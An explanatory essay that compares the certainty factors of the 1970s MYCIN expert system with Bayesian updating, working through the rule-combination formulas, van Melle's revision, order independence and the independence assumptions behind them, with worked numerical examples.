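# Certainty factors and Bayesian updating: how MYCIN-style rules diverge from probability, and when they overstate evidence

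## Rule-based expert systems and Bayesian updating

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a specialised field by applying knowledge from human experts. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an influential early expert system, in the 1970s. It advised physicians on diagnosing and treating blood infections and, later, meningitis. Most of its rules did not hold with certainty, so its builders gave them certainty factors, numbers between -1 and 1 that represent how much a rule's evidence raises or lowers belief in its conclusion. Certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Probability theory already had a method for this, Bayesian updating, and a common complaint about certainty factors is that they overstate evidence compared with that method.

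### MYCIN and its rules

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) traces MYCIN to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s that worked out the structure of unknown organic compounds. Edward Shortliffe was a medical student who had come across artificial intelligence in a computer science course. For his dissertation, he combined the medical knowledge of Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist, and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician, with programming ideas from Bruce Buchanan and Cordell Green. The group first wanted a program that would monitor hospital prescriptions and flag bad antibiotic choices. They soon saw that the monitor would need expert knowledge of antibiotics, and they built a consultation program instead.

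A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism from a culture, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long for a drug. The physician has to choose one using partial information, such as how the organism stains, its shape, whether it grows without oxygen, and the patient's history. Many physicians chose badly. Buchanan and Shortliffe cite a 1972 study of a 500-bed community hospital, in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of the antibiotic decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

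The program had two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base held the medical knowledge as IF-THEN rules of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence for C." One rule, for instance, pointed to a streptococcus if the organism stained gram-positive, had the round shape of a coccus and grew in chains. The inference engine applied the rules, mostly by working backward from a goal. To find out about C, it looked for rules that conclude C, took their conditions as new goals, and repeated the process until it reached something only the physician could answer. It then displayed a question on the screen.

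In 1975 MYCIN had about 200 rules, all on bacteremia (bacteria in the blood). A later version had about 500, most of the new ones on meningitis, and all but about 60 carried certainty factors.

DENDRAL had needed no measure of a rule's strength because its rules were categorical, meaning that the conclusion followed whenever the condition held. But Cohen and Axline used words such as "suggests" or "lends credence to" when they talked about infections, as Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter of the same book. Several rules could also bear on the same organism in one consultation, some for it and some against. MYCIN therefore needed a number for the strength of each rule and a procedure for combining those numbers.

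### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayesian updating starts from a prior probability, the probability of a hypothesis *h* before some piece of evidence *e* comes in. In diagnosis, a natural prior is the base rate, the share of comparable patients who have the disease. The posterior probability, P(h | e), is the probability of *h* given the evidence. Patrick Suppes, a Stanford professor who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, stated Bayes' theorem in words for clinicians in *The Logic of Clinical Judgment*: the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

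The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem gives one expression for the posterior probability of *h* and another for that of not-*h*:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(not-h | e) = P(e | not-h) × P(not-h) / P(e)

Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels P(e), which is often the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the odds form:

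posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is P(e | h) / P(e | not-h). A ratio of 4 means the finding is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Rates of 80% and 20% have the same effect on the odds as rates of 4% and 1%. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

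With two findings, the second likelihood ratio should take account of the first, since a finding may be less informative once another is known. Almost everyone simplifies this by assuming conditional independence. Two findings are conditionally independent if knowing one does not change the probability of the other, both among patients who have the disease and among patients who do not. Each finding then has the same likelihood ratio whether or not the other is known, so the combined likelihood ratio is the product of the two.

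Suppose the prior is 0.2 and a patient shows two conditionally independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Stage | Odds of *h* | Probability of *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1/4 | 0.2 |
| After the first finding | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | 0.5 |
| After the second finding | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.8 |

Counting patients gives the same answer. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease and 800 do not, and each finding occurs in 80% of those with the disease and 20% of those without it. Both findings occur in 128 of the 200 (80% of 80%) and in 32 of the 800 (20% of 20%). Of the 160 patients with both findings, 128 have the disease, so the probability of disease is 0.8.

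The same count shows that two findings can be conditionally independent without being independent in the whole population. Each finding occurs in 320 of the 1,000 patients. If the two were unrelated in the whole population, about 102 patients would show both, but 160 do. The findings occur together more often because the disease makes both of them more common. Among patients with the disease, and among those without it, they are unrelated. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, points out that most workers in the field assume independence only within each of these groups. Assuming it for the whole population as well is much stronger. If one finding proves the disease, for example, any other finding that is independent of it in both senses has no diagnostic value.

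Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014, written in the 1980s) traces this version to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1878 called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence" because these logarithms add like weights on a scale. In base 2, the example starts at -2, each finding adds 2, and the total is +2, which is odds of 4 to 1. Probability theory thus already had a single number for what a piece of evidence contributes, and these numbers can be added when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent.

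### Why the MYCIN team turned away from probability

The team first planned to give the rules probabilistic weights between 0 and 1, and looked to Bayes' rule, which most medical diagnosis programs of the time used, to combine them. Several things discouraged them from this approach.

One was the lack of data. Adams, who was otherwise critical of MYCIN's method, agreed that this was the main practical limit on using Bayes' theorem in medicine, because nobody had records good enough to estimate the prior and conditional probabilities accurately.

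The number of probabilities required was as much of a problem as their quality. Henrion (1986) notes in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* that a complete description of how *m* true-or-false propositions bear on one another takes 2^m - 1 probabilities. Ten propositions need 1,023, and twenty need more than a million. Assuming conditional independence cuts the count drastically, but a program with 50 candidate organisms and 40 possible findings would still need 2,000 conditional probabilities and 49 priors. Adams thought that even with independence, most realistically complex applications would require an unmanageable number of estimates.

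The usual simplified scheme also had a poor reputation, and researchers called it "idiot Bayes". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true and that the findings are conditionally independent given each hypothesis. A patient with two infections at once violates the first assumption, and a pair of symptoms with a common mechanism violates the second. Heckerman describes certainty factors as an attempt to avoid these assumptions.

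In their 1975 paper, *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*, Shortliffe and Buchanan discuss the streptococcus rule, to which their expert had given a strength of 0.7. If 0.7 is the probability that the organism is a streptococcus, the probability that it is something else must be 0.3. The expert rejected this because he considered the stain, the shape and the chains evidence for a streptococcus, and thought it made no sense to call them evidence against one to any degree.

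The expert was right about the evidence, but this is not a good reason to reject probability. Suppose that one organism in ten is a streptococcus before anyone looks at the slide, and that the three observations raise the probability to 0.7. The probability of "not a streptococcus" has then fallen from 0.9 to 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 21 in favour of a streptococcus, and nothing in the calculation counts against it. The 0.3 remains because a streptococcus was improbable to begin with. Horvitz and Heckerman distinguish absolute belief (how probable the hypothesis is now) from change in belief (how far the evidence moved it). They find the same confusion in the philosophy of science from which the MYCIN team was borrowing, where Rudolf Carnap had used "degree of confirmation" for both. The expert's discomfort was a good reason to want a measure of change, which the likelihood ratio provides.

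The complaint about data is also weaker than it looks, at least as an argument for certainty factors in particular. Certainty factors usually came from an expert's judgment, and experts can estimate probabilities that way too. Henrion makes roughly this reply, arguing that probability seems to need vast amounts of data only if probabilities are read as observed frequencies rather than degrees of belief. He also argues that most propositions depend directly on only a few others, so a network of direct dependencies (a belief network) needs far fewer estimates than the full description. But Henrion was writing in 1986, when the network methods he relied on were only a few years old, and they were not available when Shortliffe was writing his dissertation. Shortliffe later came round to them, and he and Heckerman conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks overcome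 many of the limitations of the certainty-factor model.

The team's priorities also mattered. Early on, Suppes pressed them to say whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. They answered that they wanted a program that performed well and that physicians could follow, not a model of either kind of thinking. Some of them preferred a scheme with one number per rule to a sounder one that would have required experts to supply two or more. In January 1976 Shortliffe drew up alternatives, including one that used prior probabilities. The group did not implement that one, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already making good decisions.

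### What it means to overstate evidence

A method overstates evidence when it moves a probability further from the shared prior than Bayesian updating on the same evidence does. In the example with two findings, both methods start at 0.2 and Bayesian updating ends at 0.8. A method that ends at 0.9 overstates the evidence, and one that ends at 0.7 understates it. The same definition applies to evidence against a hypothesis. If Bayesian updating lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, a method that lowers it to 0.05 overstates the evidence.

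A certainty factor is not a probability, so comparing the two requires a shared prior. A certainty factor of 0.7 cannot be compared directly with a posterior probability of 0.5. One must first use the prior to convert the 0.7 to a posterior probability, and the result depends on how one defines a certainty factor.

The Bayesian calculation also has to use the actual relationship between the findings. If the second finding in the example only repeats the first, as when the same laboratory result is entered twice, its likelihood ratio is 1 once the first is known, and the correct posterior is 0.5. Any method that still gives 0.8 overstates the evidence, including a careless application of Bayes' rule that multiplies the prior odds by 4 twice.

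An extreme probability can be correct. Four conditionally independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise a prior of 0.2 to odds of 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. Strong evidence can also leave a hypothesis improbable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives an example in which the prior is 0.005 and a test comes back positive with probability 0.99 if the hypothesis is true and 0.02 if it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds by about 50, but the posterior odds are still only 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. A program that reported 0.5 after this result would overstate the evidence considerably, even though 0.5 looks cautious.

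Poor calibration is a separate fault, and detecting it requires knowing how cases turned out. A source of probabilities is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns 0.8, for example, the hypothesis is true in about 80%. Bayesian updating can be poorly calibrated when its inputs are wrong. Suppose an expert puts both likelihood ratios at 4 when the true figure is 2. Bayes' rule then returns 0.8 for patients of whom only half have the disease. This result is badly calibrated, even though it does not overstate the evidence as the expert described it. A method that returned 0.6 from the same inputs would understate that evidence but be closer to the true frequency of 50%.

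## What a certainty factor is and how certainty factors are combined

MYCIN stored a certainty factor with each conclusion and updated it by simple arithmetic whenever another rule applied. It never computed a posterior probability, and the arithmetic is the same however one interprets the factors in terms of probability.

### The scale

A certainty factor of 1 means a hypothesis is certainly true, and -1 means it is certainly false. According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, a factor of 0 means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against is equally strong. Reversing the sign gives the factor for the opposite hypothesis. The expert who gave the streptococcus rule a strength of 0.7 was therefore not claiming any support for "not a streptococcus", which gets -0.7 rather than 0.3.

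Experts attached factors to rules, and the program attached them to facts about the patient. When it displayed a rule in English, it described a factor of 0.8 or more as "strongly suggestive evidence", one from 0.4 up to 0.8 as "suggestive" and a smaller one as "weakly suggestive". The program treated a physician's answer as certain unless the physician added a whole number from -10 to 10, which the program divided by 10. For example, a physician asked whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs could answer clumps (6), chains (3) and pairs (-8), which is much more informative than "unknown". Shortliffe says whole numbers were easier to enter and discouraged physicians from comparing them with probabilities.

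The experts meant different things by the factors they assigned. Buchanan and Shortliffe admit in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that a factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raises the probability by a fairly precise 20%, or that the expert saw some positive connection but was only 20% sure of it. Some factors came from published statistics, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis. Most mixed probability with costs and benefits. For example, the rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. Apart from rules whose conclusions were certain, the factors clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, so the experts may mostly have been classifying evidence as strong or weak. Any exact definition of a certainty factor therefore describes the actual rules only roughly.

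### From conditions to a conclusion

Suppose a simplified version of the streptococcus rule is: if the organism is a gram-positive coccus and it grows in chains, then it is a streptococcus (0.7). The physician is sure of the first condition and enters 8 out of 10 for the second, so the conditions have certainty factors of 1.0 and 0.8.

MYCIN first works out a single factor for the conditions taken together. It uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or":

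CF(A and B) = min(CF(A), CF(B))

CF(A or B) = max(CF(A), CF(B))

According to *A Conceptual Model for Inexact Reasoning in Rule-Based Systems* (van der Gaag, 1989), Shortliffe and Buchanan chose the minimum because belief in a conjunction is only as good as belief in its weaker part. In the example, the conditions together get min(1.0, 0.8) = 0.8.

The next step is sequential combination, which weakens a rule's conclusion when its condition is uncertain:

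contribution of the rule = rule's factor × max(0, CF(condition))

The rule has a certainty factor of 0.7 and its premise has a certainty of 0.8, so the rule contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 towards the conclusion that the organism is a streptococcus. If both conditions in the premise were certain, the rule would contribute the full 0.7.

Because of the max(0, …) in the formula, a rule contributes nothing when its condition is probably false. If the physician had entered -8 for chains, the rule would not have counted against a streptococcus. An expert who regarded the absence of chains as evidence against a streptococcus had to write another rule. Early MYCIN rules could include an "else" clause for such cases, but the team removed the feature because experts seldom used it.

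When a rule's conditions are joined by "or", the combined condition takes the largest of their certainty factors. Lacher's *Stanford CF Algebra* gives a teaching example in which a rule with a factor of 0.7 applies if *c* or *d* is true. If *c* has a factor of 0.9 and *d* has a factor of 0.7, the combined condition gets 0.9, and the rule contributes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Some of MYCIN's conditions discarded uncertainty. Suppose the program's best candidate for an organism's identity is staphylococcus, with a certainty factor of 0.3. If a rule tests whether the organism is a staphylococcus, that condition has a certainty of 0.3. But if the rule tests whether the identity is "known", the condition has a certainty of 1, because MYCIN counted an identity as known once its best candidate exceeded 0.2 and treated a plain "true" as certain.

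### The 0.2 threshold

MYCIN applied the same cut-off to most ordinary conditions. If a condition had a certainty factor of 0.2 or less, the program treated it as false and the rule contributed nothing. A rule with a factor of 0.8 therefore contributed 0.168 when its condition had a certainty factor of 0.21, but nothing when the condition's factor was 0.20.

The threshold mainly spared the physician pointless questions. UT Austin's *EMYCIN CF vs. Probability Theory* describes a rule with four conditions, where the first three have certainty factors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.001 and the fourth is still unknown. Without a threshold, the program might ask about the fourth, even though the answer could hardly matter. The certainty factor of the whole condition is the minimum of the four values, so it cannot exceed 0.001.

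According to Shortliffe, the team chose the 0.2 threshold by trial, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* treats it as a practical addition rather than part of the theory. The team later considered allowing individual rules to have their own thresholds but never implemented this.

MYCIN's threshold of 0.2 can cause weak evidence to be lost. If five conditions each have a certainty factor of 0.19, and each belongs to a separate rule for the same hypothesis, the five rules contribute nothing, however strong they are. UT Austin acknowledges this but says it does not seem to be a problem in practice. Van der Gaag leaves the threshold out of her analysis, as Shortliffe and Buchanan did in their 1975 paper, so the formulas alone do not always give the number that MYCIN would have produced.

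### Several rules for one hypothesis

Suppose a second rule supports a streptococcus with a factor of 0.4, a third counts against it with a factor of -0.3, and the conditions of both rules are certain. MYCIN merges these factors with the 0.56 from the first rule by parallel combination.

The 1975 paper did this with two running totals for each hypothesis, a measure of belief (MB) for the supporting evidence and a measure of disbelief (MD) for the contrary evidence. Both run from 0 to 1. Shortliffe and Buchanan defined them in terms of probabilities, but the program needed only the following arithmetic. When a supporting rule contributes *x*, or a contrary rule contributes *y* (written as a positive number), the totals change like this:

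new MB = MB + x(1 - MB)

new MD = MD + y(1 - MD)

The certainty factor is the difference between them:

CF = MB - MD

Each new rule closes a fraction of the gap between the current total and 1. After the first rule, MB is 0.56 and the gap is 0.44. The second rule closes 40% of that gap, or 0.176, which brings MB to 0.736. The third rule raises MD from 0 to 0.3. The certainty factor is MB minus MD, or 0.736 - 0.3 = 0.436.

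If a rule proves the hypothesis, the program sets the measure of belief (MB) to 1 and the measure of disbelief (MD) to 0, so earlier contrary evidence no longer counts. If a rule disproves it, the program sets MD to 1 and MB to 0, which discards earlier supporting evidence.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), which Heckerman wrote in the 1980s, describes these combination functions as approximations that Shortliffe and Buchanan justified by a list of desirable properties. They did not derive the functions from their definitions. One property is that more support should bring MB closer to 1, but only proof should make it equal 1. Two others are that a question the physician cannot answer should leave the totals unchanged, and that the order in which evidence arrives should not matter.

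Weak support from separate rules can add up to push a single hypothesis past the 0.2 threshold. For example, three rules that each contribute 0.1 produce an MB of 0.271. As more rules support the hypothesis, MB approaches 1 quickly, even when each rule is weak.

The way an expert writes a rule therefore affects the result. MYCIN did not allow "or" as the main connective of a rule, so someone who wanted to say that A, B or C supports D normally wrote three rules. If all three conditions are certain and each rule has a factor of 0.5, the three rules together give 0.875, whereas a single "or" rule with the same factor would give 0.5. Experts could get around the restriction by putting the "or" inside an "and" that had no other parts. Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledge that the three-rule result might be very different from the strength an expert would give the single rule. They could easily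 have changed the program but never did, because no clear need arose.

A similar difference exists for "and". The streptococcus rule gives the expert's judgment of two observations taken together. If each observation had its own rule, the formula would determine their combined weight. Van der Gaag criticises Shortliffe and Buchanan for using the same symbol for both cases, since the two values need not agree.

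### Van Melle's revision

The subtraction in CF = MB - MD turned out to be a mistake. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the example of eight or nine rules that all support one hypothesis, with factors between 0.4 and 0.8. Together they bring MB to about 0.999. If a single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 then applies, the result is

0.999 - 0.8 = 0.199

which is just below the threshold. MYCIN would then treat the hypothesis as false when another rule used it as a condition. More supporting evidence could not have helped much. MB cannot exceed 1, so once MD reached 0.8 the certainty factor could never rise above 0.2, short of outright proof. The same thing happened in reverse when one supporting rule met a large body of contrary evidence. Buchanan and Shortliffe say that this occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect inferences.

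Bill van Melle, a member of the Stanford group, changed the formula in about 1977. The new version divides the difference by the part of the scale that the weaker side leaves open:

CF = (MB - MD) / (1 - min(MB, MD))

If all the evidence points one way, either MB or MD is 0 and the formula gives the same result as before. The change affects only mixed evidence. It also lets the program store one number per hypothesis instead of two, because the next rule's contribution can be merged directly with the current certainty factor. If *x* is the current factor and *y* is the new contribution, the revised parallel rule has three cases:

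- If both are positive, the result is x + y - xy.
- If both are negative, the result is x + y + xy.
- If they have opposite signs, the result is (x + y) / (1 - min(|x|, |y|)).

If either number is 0, the result is the other one. Van der Gaag points out that some published versions of the formula omit this case.

The revised rule gives 0.199/0.2 = 0.995 for the example that prompted the change (the chapter prints 0.99). The table compares the two formulas for this and two other cases.

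| Evidence for | Evidence against | Original formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| 0.736 | 0.3 | 0.436 | 0.623 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the contrary rule lowers the factor only from 0.999 to 0.995, but the factor's distance from 1 grows fivefold, from 0.001 to 0.005. A contrary contribution of 0.8 always multiplies this distance by five when the supporting side is stronger. If the support had been 0.84, the same rule would have reduced the factor to 0.2.

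When the evidence is mixed and the two sides are unequal, the new formula always gives a more extreme answer than plain subtraction because it divides by a number smaller than 1. This fixed the problem van Melle was addressing, but it does not by itself show that the new answers are closer to what Bayesian updating would give.

The revised calculation for the streptococcus example is as follows.

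| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the two conditions | min(1.0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Apply the rule of 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Add the rule of 0.4 | 0.56 + 0.4 - 0.56 × 0.4 | 0.736 |
| Add the rule of -0.3 | (0.736 - 0.3) / (1 - 0.3) | 0.623 |

The result can now serve as a condition in another rule. One real MYCIN rule concludes, with a factor of 0.8, that a streptococcus from a throat culture does not belong to group D, which is equivalent to a factor of -0.8 for group D. If the site of the culture is certain, the rule's conditions together have a factor of min(1.0, 0.623) = 0.623, and the rule contributes -0.8 × 0.623 = -0.498 to the hypothesis of group D. MYCIN applied all the ordinary rules about the organism's identity before using that identity as a condition, so it used 0.623 here rather than an intermediate figure.

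EMYCIN, a general program for building expert systems, used Van Melle's version and kept the rest of MYCIN except its medical rules. Norvig (1991) also uses that version in *mycin.lisp*, a short reimplementation of MYCIN for a textbook. Norvig's code calls the parallel rule "cf-or", which makes it easy to confuse with the maximum that MYCIN used for "or" inside a condition. If two conditions are certain and each has its own rule with a certainty factor of 0.5, the parallel rule gives 0.75, while a single rule of 0.5 that joins the conditions with "or" gives 0.5.

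### Why the order of the rules does not matter

MYCIN stored the rules relevant to a hypothesis in an arbitrary order. If that order had affected the result, two copies of the program with the same rules and the same patient could have reached different conclusions.

The original version kept two running totals, MB and MD, partly so that the order of the rules would not affect the result. Suppose three rules contribute 0.5, 0.5 and -0.4. With separate totals, MB is 0.75 and MD is 0.4, so the certainty factor is 0.35 in any order. If the program had kept only the current difference, the order 0.5, -0.4, 0.5 would have given 0.1 after two rules and 0.55 after the third. The revised rule does not need separate totals.

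To see why, give each certainty factor a multiplier. A positive factor *x* has the multiplier 1/(1 - x), a negative factor has the multiplier 1 - |x|, and a factor of 0 has the multiplier 1. The parallel rule then amounts to multiplying these numbers together. For two positive factors,

1 - (x + y - xy) = (1 - x)(1 - y)

and taking the reciprocal of both sides shows that the result's multiplier is the product of the other two. For a positive factor *x* and a weaker negative factor of size *y*,

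1 - (x - y)/(1 - y) = (1 - x)/(1 - y)

and the reciprocal is again the product of the two multipliers. The remaining cases work out in the same way. Multiplication gives the same product in any order and with any grouping, so parallel combination does too. Van der Gaag credits the statistician David Spiegelhalter with showing this.

In the streptococcus example, the three contributions of 0.56, 0.4 and -0.3 have multipliers of about 2.273, 1.667 and 0.7. Their product is about 2.652, which converts back to 1 - 1/2.652 = 0.623. Combining 0.4 and -0.3 first gives 0.143, and combining that with 0.56 gives 0.623 again.

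UT Austin's *Certainty Factor Combination* notes that a factor of 1 or -1, which represents certainty, fixes the combined result at that value. A hypothesis that reaches 1 stays there even if a rule of -0.9 applies later. If one rule proves a hypothesis and another disproves it, the formula divides 0 by 0, and van der Gaag points out that the result is undefined. The rules or the physician's answers must then contain a contradiction.

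Order can still matter when a rule uses its own conclusion as a condition. MYCIN had a few such rules because one expert said he would ask about the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*. If the lesions were present, he became more confident. The program tried these rules last, so the order of the other rules made no difference. But Shortliffe acknowledges that if two or more self-referencing rules applied to the same hypothesis, their order could change the result.

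The order in which self-referencing rules apply can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a hypothesis has a certainty factor of 0.3 and two such rules apply, one with a factor of 0.8 and the other with -0.5. If the supporting rule comes first, it contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and raises the hypothesis's factor to 0.468. The contrary rule then contributes -0.234, and the final result is about 0.31. If the contrary rule comes first, it contributes -0.15 and lowers the hypothesis's factor to about 0.18. This is below the threshold, so the supporting rule no longer applies and the factor stays there.

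## The original definition, and how combining contradicts it

In their 1975 paper, Shortliffe and Buchanan defined the certainty factor as follows. If the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis,

CF(h, e) = (P(h | e) - P(h)) / (1 - P(h))

If the evidence lowers it,

CF(h, e) = (P(h | e) - P(h)) / P(h)

If the probability stays the same, the factor is 0. The definition is reasonable, but the parallel rule does not follow from it. When the factors are correctly defined and conditionally independent findings all point the same way, the rule understates the evidence. Overstatement can appear when an expert supplies a number that does not match the definition.

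### A share of the possible change

The first formula divides the rise in probability by the largest possible rise. A finding that raises the probability of a disease from 0.2 to 0.5 covers 0.3 of the 0.8 between the prior and certainty, so its factor is 0.375. A finding that lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.05 covers 0.15 of the 0.2 between the prior and zero, so its factor is -0.75. Van der Gaag's *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory* quotes Shortliffe and Buchanan's reasoning for the formula. They took 1 - P(h) as an estimate of the expert's disbelief in the hypothesis, so a positive factor is the proportion of that disbelief the evidence removes.

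The definition resolves the streptococcus expert's objection. In the earlier example, his observations raise the probability of a streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.7, so the factor is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, for a streptococcus and about -0.67 for "not a streptococcus".

Turning a factor back into a posterior probability requires the prior. A positive factor gives P(h) + CF × (1 - P(h)), and a negative one gives P(h) × (1 + CF). The same factor can therefore stand for evidence of very different strength. Here is what a factor of 0.5 means at three priors:

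| Prior | Posterior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.1 |

For a positive factor, the likelihood ratio is 1 + CF / (P(h) × (1 - CF)). MYCIN stored a factor with each rule but no prior, so under this definition a rule's factor is correct only for patients with the prior the expert had in mind. In a hospital where one patient in five has the disease, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 6 has a factor of 0.5. In a hospital where one patient in twenty has it, the finding separates the sick from the healthy just as well, but its factor drops to 0.2.

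### Measure Z

Philosophers who study how evidence supports hypotheses have arrived at the same quantity and call it measure Z. In *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) began with eight measures from the literature, including the plain difference P(h | e) - P(h) and a rescaled likelihood ratio. They first required that conclusive proof always score higher than anything short of proof. The plain difference fails because proof of a hypothesis that already had a probability of 0.9 scores only 0.1, while much weaker evidence for an improbable hypothesis can score 0.4. Of the eight measures, only the rescaled likelihood ratio passes.

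Crupi and his co-authors then repaired the seven measures that failed by dividing each by the value it takes when the evidence proves the hypothesis, or refutes it. All seven became the same formula, the 1975 definition. The only earlier appearance they report is in a 1958 paper by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, and they do not mention MYCIN.

Their second requirement separates Z from the rescaled likelihood ratio. A playing card cannot be both an ace and a face card, so each proposition refutes the other. Suppose two devices, each 95% accurate, examine one card, and one reports an ace while the other reports a face card. The two reports almost exclude each other, and Crupi and colleagues see no reason why either should count more heavily against the other. Z gives the same value in both directions, but the rescaled likelihood ratio gives different values.

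Branden Fitelson, who favours measures that rank evidence as the likelihood ratio does, raises an objection to Z in *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021). But even if Z is the best way to score a single piece of evidence, the scores for two findings may not be enough to work out their combined score. MYCIN needed to combine findings, which Crupi and his co-authors were not trying to do.

MYCIN also used certainty factors to rank hypotheses for further action, which is a poor use for a measure of change. Adams gives an example with two hypotheses and one body of evidence:

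| | Prior | Posterior | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The second hypothesis has the higher certainty factor but is still less probable than the first. Adams points out that the problem would disappear if all hypotheses had the same prior. The likelihood ratios (2.25 and 16) put the hypotheses in the same wrong order, so the problem is not peculiar to certainty factors. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Buchanan and Shortliffe largely accept the criticism. They reply that MYCIN looked for a group of leading hypotheses, and that if it had needed a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the highest factor identified it.

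### Whether a factor can stay fixed

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* argues that the definition makes belief depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose the prior is 0.4, a supporting finding has a factor of 0.7, and a contrary finding has a factor of -0.5. If the supporting finding comes first, it raises the probability to 0.82, and the contrary finding then halves it to 0.41. If the contrary finding comes first, it lowers the probability to 0.2, and the supporting finding then raises it to 0.76, so the order determines whether the hypothesis ends up more likely than not.

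This is a serious problem for anyone who applies the factors one after another. In fairness to the definition, though, the example uses each factor twice, with two different priors. The 0.7 describes a rise from 0.4. The definition doesn't imply that the same finding must also raise the probability 70% of the way to 1 when it starts at 0.2.

Bayesian updating shows what the factors should be. With a prior probability of 0.4, the two findings have likelihood ratios of about 6.83 and 0.375. If they are conditionally independent, the posterior is 0.631 in either order. When the supporting finding comes first, the contrary one lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.631, so its factor at that point is -0.23 rather than -0.5. When the contrary finding comes first, the supporting one raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.631, so its factor is 0.54 rather than 0.7. The definition gives consistent results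 if the factor is recalculated at each step, so the contradiction comes from holding it fixed.

Horvitz and Heckerman call a measure of change modular if its value does not depend on what other evidence has already come in. Shortliffe and Buchanan implicitly assumed modularity by writing the factor as a function of the hypothesis and one piece of evidence. Modularity is attractive because an expert can write a rule without thinking about every other rule, and a programmer can add or remove rules one at a time.

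Unlike the likelihood ratio, the 1975 factor is not modular even under conditional independence, because its value depends on the evidence already considered. Horvitz and Heckerman show this with a prior of 0.01 and a finding whose likelihood ratio is 99. The finding brings the odds to 1 to 1, which raises the probability to 0.5 and gives a factor of about 0.5. Suppose a second, conditionally independent finding has the same ratio. It raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, which is 98% of the remaining distance to 1, so its factor is 0.98. The two findings are equally strong, and their factors differ only because one came after the other. Heckerman's remedy was to redefine certainty factors as rescaled likelihood ratios.

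MYCIN merged certainty factors with one another and never applied them to a probability, so the order-dependence example does not describe how it ran. The revised parallel rule combines 0.7 and -0.5 into 0.4 in either order. MYCIN therefore avoided order-dependence, but with a formula that nobody had derived from the definition. With a prior of 0.4, the combined factor of 0.4 corresponds to a posterior of 0.64, close to the Bayesian 0.631. That prior happens to be favourable, so the close match does not show that the formula gives good answers in general.

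### The independence that the rule needs

Adams asked what would have to be true for the parallel rule to be exact. By Bayes' theorem, the measure of belief from a supporting finding satisfies

1 - MB = P(e | not-h) / P(e)

For two supporting findings, the parallel rule multiplies the two values of 1 - MB. This is correct if the findings are independent both among patients without the disease and in the whole population. For contrary evidence, the corresponding equation is 1 - MD = P(e | h) / P(e), and the rule is correct if the findings are independent both among patients with the disease and in the whole population.

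Adams concluded that a substantial part of the MYCIN model was ordinary probability theory with strong independence assumptions. He considered it significant that Shortliffe and Buchanan, who had set out to build an alternative to probability, had rebuilt part of it. Van der Gaag likewise finds that only some parts of the model are consistent with its basis in probability theory.

The assumptions also limit which numbers an expert may use. If two findings are independent both in the whole population and among patients with the disease, then

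P(h | e1 and e2) = P(h | e1) × P(h | e2) / P(h)

The left side cannot exceed 1. If the prior is 1/11, a first finding with a measure of belief of 0.7 raises the probability to 8/11, eight times the prior. The second finding can then multiply the probability by at most 11/8, so on its own it can raise the prior from 1/11 to no more than 1/8. An expert who has written one rule of 0.7 for this disease can therefore give another a measure of belief of at most 0.0375 (Adams prints 0.035). MYCIN's experts, whose factors clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, did not know of this limit, and Adams complains that Shortliffe and Buchanan never mention it.

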